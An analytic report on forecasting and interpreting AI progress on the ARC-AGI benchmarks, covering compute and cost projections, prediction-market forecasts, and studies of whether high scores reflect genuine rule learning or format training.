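| The same team could reach 85% | 35% | Apparently untested; o3-preview scored 82.8% at $22 and 91.5% at $1,900 |
| The same method would beat typical workers if run on a next-generation model with much better vision | 60% | Apparently untested in this form |
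| The same method and model would reach 85% | 30% | Apparently untested in this form |
| Next-generation models would substantially advance ARC-AGI scores | 80% | Correct |

The o3-preview results come from the 400 public tasks, and the $22 per task is based on the 111 million tokens that ARC Prize recorded and the current price estimate of $80 per million. The results broadly support the 70% prediction but don't strictly confirm it, because OpenAI was not limited to three engineers or $10 million, and o3-preview may not have been a fine-tuned GPT-4o. On the same evidence, the 85% prediction narrowly failed, since the run that cost under $100 per task fell 2.2 points short.

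The closest evidence for the third and fourth predictions comes from systems that changed both the method and the model. Moghe and Chin's system scored 67.25% on the public tasks with DeepSeek V3.2, above the human average, and Berman's scored 79.6% with Grok 4, but neither reached 85%.

Greenblatt also forecast more broadly that ARC-AGI would be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale". Chollet took o3-preview's result as proof of the opposite, writing for ARC Prize that applying more compute to GPT-4 could not have achieved it. Both were partly right. Greenblatt correctly predicted that language models would solve the test, and that a method costing ten times as much as human labour would soon cost far less. But larger-scale pretraining had barely raised scores, and the gains came after companies added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

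### Whether 100% is too expensive

Vahdati and colleagues' claim that reaching 100% by spending more is "economically prohibitive" depends on the starting point as well as on their slope. Their own figures give very different costs:

| Starting system | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 100% at 15 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,500 | About $31,000 |
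| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | About $1.80 |

Only the first of these costs would be prohibitive. The last is about three to six times the $0.30 to $0.60 they give as the cost of a person. The slope supports their conclusion only if the starting point is an old, costly system.

A stronger argument for the survey's view is that a straight line is too optimistic near the top of the scale, and the survey does say that the final points cost disproportionately more. On a logistic curve, no budget is enough to reach 100%. The survey's claim hasn't been strictly refuted, since the best models have stopped at 98.5%, though faulty tasks may explain the last 1.5 points. The claim also depends heavily on using 100%, a panel score, as the human level. When the survey came out, models could already match the average person's 60.2% for 17 cents a task.

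### Measuring training compute by imitation

The estimates so far are for inference compute. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method, often called the direct approach, for estimating training compute. They wanted to forecast AI able to transform the economy, but designed the method to work for any task that people perform by producing a sequence of symbols, such as writing a paper or playing chess.

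The method assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. But a model can be competent without working like a human, as when a program plays superb Go in a style no human would use. Imitation may therefore be harder than competence, so the compute needed for perfect imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level work.

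An ideal judge connects imitation to the loss. The judge reads a text token by token to decide whether a person or a model wrote it, knows how likely each is to write any given token, and updates the odds accordingly. If a person wrote the text, each token raises the log odds of the right answer by an average of the reducible loss, the part of the model's prediction error that more compute can remove. The judge therefore needs more text when the reducible loss is lower.

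A judge who begins undecided and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of ln(9) = 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong conclusion a tenth of the time, so the log-odds must move toward the right answer by an average of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. The corrected scaling law described earlier gives a reducible loss of 0.14 per token for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, so an ideal judge would identify that model's writing after about 1.76 / 0.14 = 13 tokens.

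Human judges are much slower, because they overlook most of the statistical evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a person needs. With a slowdown of 50, the 13 tokens become about 600. The length of text at which a judge can reliably identify the model is what they call its *k*-performance:

*k* ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / reducible loss

Making *k* ten times longer requires a tenth of the reducible loss, which takes about 400,000 times as much training compute under the corrected law. For a text of 10,000 tokens, roughly a scientific paper, the answer depends heavily on the slowdown:

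| Slowdown | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0018 | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 0.0088 | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 0.044 | 7 × 10²⁶ |

Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked colleagues at Epoch AI and averaged their estimates. The resulting distribution has 70% of its probability between about 10 and 289, which is nearly the whole range of the table. The same colleagues estimated that a transformative model would have to sustain text of between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu then converted compute into dates using assumptions about algorithms, hardware and the share of world output that people would spend on training.

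Their first distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies had already used, which would mean that transformative AI already existed. They revised the distribution to reflect that it didn't, but said they had no principled way to do so.

The estimate also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond its data. Barnett and Besiroglu used the original constants, which give a compute estimate for the middle row about 100 times as high as the corrected ones do. A more serious problem is that the reducible loss in that row, 0.0088, is less than a third of the standard error in the irreducible loss. If the true randomness of human text is even 0.01 below the fitted value, the formula implies that no amount of compute would let a model write 10,000 tokens that pass.

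Applying the method to ARC-AGI shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of data. A typical answer grid has 90 cells, so the calculation here assumes that a model must produce 90 tokens without being identified as a model. With no slowdown, the scaling law for ordinary text gives a requirement of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With a slowdown of 50, the requirement falls below 10²⁰ FLOP. This lower figure is plainly wrong, since GPT-3 was trained with over 3,000 times that much and scored 0%. The error arises because predicting web pages well is not the same as predicting how people fill in a puzzle grid. A proper estimate would need a scaling law fitted to human solutions of tasks with novel rules.

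A perfect imitation of average test-takers would copy their mistakes and score about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. To bound the compute needed for a higher score, the data would also have to come from people who achieve that score.

Early success can't refute an upper bound, so AI passing average human scores by 2026 is little evidence for or against the method. The method would fail if a model became indistinguishable from people but still couldn't do the work. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing it on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the bound with the compute that strong programs used. They also describe an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence.

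### A conversion based on human variation

Redwood Research gives figures for converting compute into time without a curve of test scores. It guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a gain of 1.2 standard deviations, and it estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year through bigger training runs and better algorithms. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations a year. At that pace, a model that matched the median member of a profession would match the 98th percentile about 17 months later.

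This calculation usefully defines the human level as an explicit percentile, but it is hard to use on ARC-AGI because most people in the H-ARC study tried only five tasks, too few to distinguish the 84th percentile from the 98th. According to the post, AI also has a different mix of strengths from people, so a model may be far above the human range on one skill and below it on another.

### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

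Some forecasters gave dates or probabilities without doing the calculation. In the copies of prediction sites discussed here, they tended to underestimate how well commercial models would do and, in one case, overestimated the results of the competition.

In early 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* was February 2026, based on only six forecasters. Under a literal reading of the question, this had already happened, since o3-preview scored 87.5% in December 2024. If only runs within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit count, it happened in late 2025. The same ambiguity arose on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Greenblatt ran a question there about reaching 85% on the public leaderboard, and a commenter suggested it should resolve "no" because o3-preview had gone well over the cost limit.

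The clearest forecasting mistake was about ARC-AGI-2. In October 2025, Manifold traders gave a 6% chance that the top score would reach 50% that year, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December. A year earlier, Chollet had erred in the other direction when he predicted that o3 might score under 30%. He was correct, but the released model scored only a tenth of that.

Forecasts for the compute-limited competition look quite different. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in mid-December 2024, shortly after the 2024 competition ended with a record score of 55.5%. The prize requires 85% on the private tasks. Nobody won it, partly because the organizers moved the competition to ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues report a top score of 24%. Traders therefore had to predict the competition's rules as well as its scores, and one complained that the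 switch was unfair to people who had worked on the old tasks.

Forecasters at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, got that top score right. Their final forecast for *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* gave a 54% probability to the range from 20% to 30%. But they made it as the competition closed, so they had to predict only a short way ahead.

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gave a 45% chance in June 2026 that a fully open-source system would score 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about 42 cents each. This was still possible as of the latest results, in November 2026, though Case and Danger's combined system scored only 31.5%. DeepSeek's general models have scored over 60% for a few cents, but without the competition's restrictions on hardware and internet access.

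### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is dated March 25. Traders were already betting on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* when the scoring rules changed on April 14, less than three weeks later. The market's creator chose to apply the new, more generous rules. The launch rules capped scores at 100%, so anyone who predicted a score above the human baseline would have been certain to lose under them.

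In mid-June, this market gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 50% on September 3, about four months before the traders' median date. That is a good forecast for a small market, given that ARC Prize had recorded only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Traders in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had also favoured OpenAI in May, though only at 32%, with Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%.

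When Alberto extrapolated to saturation by the end of the year, he compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July with GPT-5.5's 0.43% three months before. Those two scores are consistent with dates nearly three years apart:

| What stays constant every three months | 50% reached | 98% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Gain in action efficiency (the square root of the score) | January 2027 | May 2027 |
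| Factor multiplying the odds (logistic curve) | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Factor multiplying the score | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Actual date | September 2026 | September 2026, with the Provider Adapter |

The fastest curve fits best here, but it's a poor general rule. It multiplies the score by 18 every three months, a rate that would push the score past 100% in less than three more months. It also predicted 98% without specifying a harness, and Astra reached only 62.7% with the Standard one. Fitting a curve to the square roots of the scores is better justified in theory because it undoes the squaring in RHAE, but that curve predicted 98% eight months too late.

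Astra passed 50% on the hidden games with the same Standard harness, so a better model was enough to reach that score. Alberto had predicted that it would take a better harness, not a smarter model. Earlier evidence gave his prediction some support, since OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

### What a defensible projection would report

A useful projection should first define its human-level score, since "human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could mean 60% or 98%. For a score below 100%, it should also give the cost at which that score counts. It should use several curves that fit the data and report the range of results, because using a single curve hides the largest uncertainty in step three. It should also give a source and a range for the shift rate, which should come from comparisons at equal scores.

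Applied to o3-preview in December 2024, this approach would have estimated the number of years until a score of 98% cost $5 per task, the price ARC Prize put on a person's solution:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Straight line | Logistic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.9 years | 8.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 50-fold | 2.9 years | 4.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 390-fold | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.4 years |

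The actual wait was at most 1.3 years, shorter than any of the nine estimates, even though the bottom row uses a rate that nobody knew until a year later. Varying the curve and the shift rate doesn't cover the full uncertainty, because a new model can start its own curve. A sensible range would therefore begin with the next generation of models, only months away, and its late end would allow for the possibility that scores level off.

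Projections are safer once AI has reached human-level scores, because they only have to extrapolate cost. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's cheapest run scored 98.6% at about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $35 per finished game. If the cost falls five- to tenfold a year from September 2026, AI will match the human price between August 2027 and January 2028. If the cost falls 50-fold a year, AI will match it in March 2027.

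## Whether a human-level score shows human-level rule learning

GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can finish the test's hidden games efficiently, but the score alone doesn't establish that it learns unfamiliar rules as people do. A model could also score highly because it has practised on many similar games or found a rule that works on the test but would fail elsewhere.

### Practice on the format

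Private scoring tasks protect against contamination, where a model trains on the test questions, but not against format training, where a developer trains the model on many similar tasks. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts such training as experience, so a score that depends on it is weaker evidence of an ability to learn.

OpenAI trained o3-preview on public tasks from the first ARC-AGI test, and *PotARCin* cites a document in which Anthropic reports doing the same with Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize publishes these tasks for practice, so neither company broke a rule.

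Outsiders know much less about training for ARC-AGI-3. The main established fact is that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the full test became public. The Decoder speculates that annotators could have marked useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and that reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploration and planning, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Vahdati and colleagues note that ARC Prize released three public preview games in July 2025, so developers of earlier models could have practised on the format too. Those models still scored below 1%, which weakens the case for attributing the gain to the full test's release.

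Hiding the format makes this kind of practice harder. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, models must choose the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch doesn't disclose which game. But this also means outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar the variant is.

### Opus 5 on private games

The best evidence on format training comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 had become much better at learning rules in general, it should have made a large gain on Witness too. It scored 43.4 on Witness, and The Decoder reports that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also led Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it was statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

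Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game, a puzzle built from common mechanics, before making its first move. It scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but that Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the first puzzle may not test novelty, because its mechanics are familiar, and that the second result may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less.

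The two gains are hard to compare because the starting points differ. If Opus 5 gained fewer points on Witness than the 28.7 it gained on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 must already have scored about 15 or more on Witness, much further from zero than on ARC-AGI-3. Still, the results suggest that part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that test or to games like it. They don't show how large that part was, and they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

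### What remains of the claimed limit on combining rules

We can also test whether an ability is general by checking whether it carries over to a harder version of the same test. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores were two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They argued that the second test has the same format and requires the same knowledge, but raises the average number of steps in a rule from 1.3 to 2.7. On this view, the drop must come from a weakness in combining steps.

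By July 2026, the fall was much smaller for the best models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% and 90.4% on the two tests, a relative fall of 7%. The relative falls in the survey already ranged from 12% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 26% for Opus 4.6 to 70–77% for competition entries.

Compounding errors, as in the long tasks described earlier, explain much of this variation. If a system is equally reliable at every step, going from 1.3 steps to 2.7 raises its score to the power of 2.7/1.3, or about 2.1:

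| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, predicted from the extra steps | ARC-AGI-2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI (competition) | 55.5% | 29% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 86% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 92% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 95% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 97% | 95.8% |

Longer tasks lower an unreliable system's score much more than a reliable one's. The large falls in the survey are therefore partly explained by how often those systems got single steps wrong. Every system also scored lower than the calculation predicts, so ARC-AGI-2 is harder in other ways, such as having rules that change with context. But this additional loss shrinks from 17 points for the first two systems to about one point for GPT-6.2.

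The survey also argued that leading models narrow the gap only by spending far more per task. Later results contradict this. DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 fell from 89.0% to 61.4%, a relative drop of 31%, and cost four cents per ARC-AGI-2 task, a fifth of what the 2025 competition winner cost.

Two parts of the survey's interpretation still stand. Longer and more complex rules still cause more failures, since Opus 5 fails nearly four times as often on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. The survey also suggests that the gains may come mostly from training on huge numbers of artificial puzzles that cover the likely combinations of rules. Outsiders can't check this without the companies' training data, and the scores alone don't show whether models can combine rules in new ways or were already trained on most of the combinations.

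### Three kinds of error

Records of play show what a model has learned in more detail than scores do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and describes three common errors. Both models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, the player must copy a small picture by turning a bucket to the correct side and dipping it. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these findings into a way to copy the picture, and it scored 0%.

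Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player transforms a symbol to match another, as the arcade game Breakout. It then used its moves to test rules that didn't apply.

The third error was winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was simple enough to win anyway. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. RHAE would give such a lucky win the same credit as a win based on the right rule, although the low weight on early levels limits the effect on the score.

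The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept switching to others. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified that objects moved as mirror images, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize had AI tools compare each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so for that model the study used a separate mode that prompts it to describe its thinking. The study didn't analyse human play in the same way. People make these kinds of mistakes too, and Liu and colleagues' recordings of players thinking aloud could show how often.

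Some of the errors may come from the harness. OpenAI later found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. A player who forgets why they made each move would probably reconsider questions they had already settled and learn little from a win.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the study would encourage critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. Their view was a reasonable reading of the models tested, but later models played differently.

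### Written models of the games

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In a game like cd82, one rule might be that a certain key gives the bucket a quarter turn. With enough such rules, a player can work out the result of ten moves without making any of them. Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

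Here the model connects separate observations into an account of the whole game. Failing to do so was the most common error in the May study. ARC Prize doesn't say how often Astra did this, and the rules a model writes down may not drive its moves. But Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. A player can win one easy level with a false theory, as Opus 4.7 did, but is unlikely to win nearly every level of 55 games that way.

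A high score may also depend on rules that people worked out for the model. In the hand-built harness experiment mentioned earlier, which ARC Prize ran with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the game the harness's makers knew and 0% on the unfamiliar one. The high score on the first game means that the model could see the screen and use the controls well enough, so neither explains its failure on the second. There, it lacked a strategy like the one people had supplied for the first game. The Decoder reports that Chollet argues a general intelligence shouldn't need such help, since ordinary people manage without it.

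The test covers one model and only two results, but it is a good reason to distrust high scores on public games from custom-built harnesses. It applies much less to Astra's verified scores, because the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses contain no strategies for particular games and ARC Prize ran both on hidden games.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, examined whether models that give correct answers have found the rule the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style tasks that are meant to be easy for people and are built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores on these tasks of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

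Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks on the first attempt when it received the grids as numbers. People, who saw coloured pictures, solved 73% on the first attempt. The human score may be lower than the earlier 91% because it counts only first attempts.

Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule and judged whether it matched the intended one. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule reproduced all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels in the file that a person looking at the picture never sees.

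| Model, with Python | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those based on an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. However, Beger and colleagues couldn't classify another 19% because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. If they were like the rest, it would be about 9%. People probably did rely on the intended rules more often than o3, but how much more is uncertain.

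With images, the score instead understated how well the models had understood the tasks, because all three found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Both findings come from mid-2025 models. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models depend on the usual numerical format in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

An unintended rule may fit every example and give the right answer. In that case, the designers' rule is better only because it would work on more grids, so a direct check is to try the unintended rule on more grids.

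### More uses of the same rule

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. They made 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts and gave each task ten test grids. They reviewed all 1,600 tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

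The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It scored highest on tasks about the centre of a grid (83%) and lowest on counting tasks (33%). Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

If the models had either understood each rule completely or not at all, they would have got all ten grids right on 63.5% of tasks, compared with only about 1% if their successes had been scattered at random. Their actual results were in between, so they often solved some grids of a task and failed others that followed the same rule. Either their rules were slightly wrong or they made mistakes applying them. A solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in 20 wrong would get all ten right only 60% of the time, so we need a human score under the same standard for comparison.

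Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity while the models read the tasks. Tasks that involved the same operation, such as moving or removing objects, produced similar activity even when their rules and scenes were quite different. Sharing one of the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside", had less effect on how similar the activity was. The models therefore seem to form real abstractions, though not always the ones the designers intended.

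*PotARCin*, from the Santa Fe group, tests whether models can use a rule in other ways. After seeing the examples, a model must write the rule as a program, pick out valid examples, invent a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, five leading models produced the correct output grid 63–89% of the time but passed all five tests on only 21–58% of tasks. On 50 new tasks, they passed all five tests 1–8% of the time.

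Part of the fall comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver with an 85% chance on each, independent of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers didn't give people the five tests, so nobody knows whether a typical person would do much better than 8%.

The models' judgments of wrong answers made by people are more telling. On the new tasks, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of these answers as correct. They were usually much better at spotting errors that a computer had introduced. Human mistakes often follow a rule close to the right one, so rejecting them requires a precise grasp of the rule.

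### Exploring without a goal

ConceptARC and *PotARCin* use static grids. AutumnBench is more like ARC-AGI-3, but it separates learning how a world works from winning a game in it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world with no goal and can restart it at any time. The player then takes one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when one of the world's rules changes, or reaching a target arrangement. A player with a false theory, like Opus 4.7's in ka59, should be less likely to pass these tests by luck.

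Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was close to the maximum and higher than the models' scores in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of test. But the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model got a single attempt. If five of 20 people reached the target arrangement, the human score for that problem would still be 100%. The study shows that able or motivated people beat these models, but it is weaker evidence about the average person.

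The difference in how people and models explored doesn't depend on success in the same way. People used about an eighth of their actions to restart the world and another eighth to wait and see what happened. No model used more than 7% of its actions for the two combined, and Claude Sonnet 4 never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat similar moves, as someone would when checking a hypothesis. Warrier and colleagues think this helped people learn, but note that they haven't shown it.

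When Warrier and colleagues ranked the five models by cost, scores rose steadily with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. Because these are five different models, the comparison doesn't measure what more compute would do for any one of them.

None of these studies includes the models that now score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The oldest results may therefore be out of date, just as the below-1% scores on ARC-AGI-3 were within months.

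### Real progress, but not proof of general intelligence

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that solving the test wouldn't prove artificial general intelligence, and it said so again after Astra scored 99.9%. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are narrow, respond the same way every time and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Chollet's argument that a true general intelligence would solve ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with ARC Prize's position, because a narrower system might solve it too.

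The foundation nevertheless calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, and it attributed Opus 5's earlier lead to stronger logical reasoning. Results from other games give this view some support. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see on the screen. The model also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, OpenAI chose these examples, and the model may have known many of the second game's rules in advance because it is a sequel.

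*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* gives a smaller example, from someone who doesn't sell models. The writer built a ten-room adventure in April 2026 in which the player must find three keys and work out how a crank turns a rotating room. Opus 5 was the first model to finish it with the writer's harness. This is a single game in an old genre, but Anthropic is unlikely to have trained for it.

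Ning's view allows for both format training and real progress. He compares ARC-AGI-3 to early coding tests, which developers targeted first and soon saturated. Harder and more varied tests followed, and models eventually became useful for real programming. If interactive reasoning develops the same way, training for ARC-AGI-3 may be an early step towards a broader ability, even if a high score comes well before that ability.
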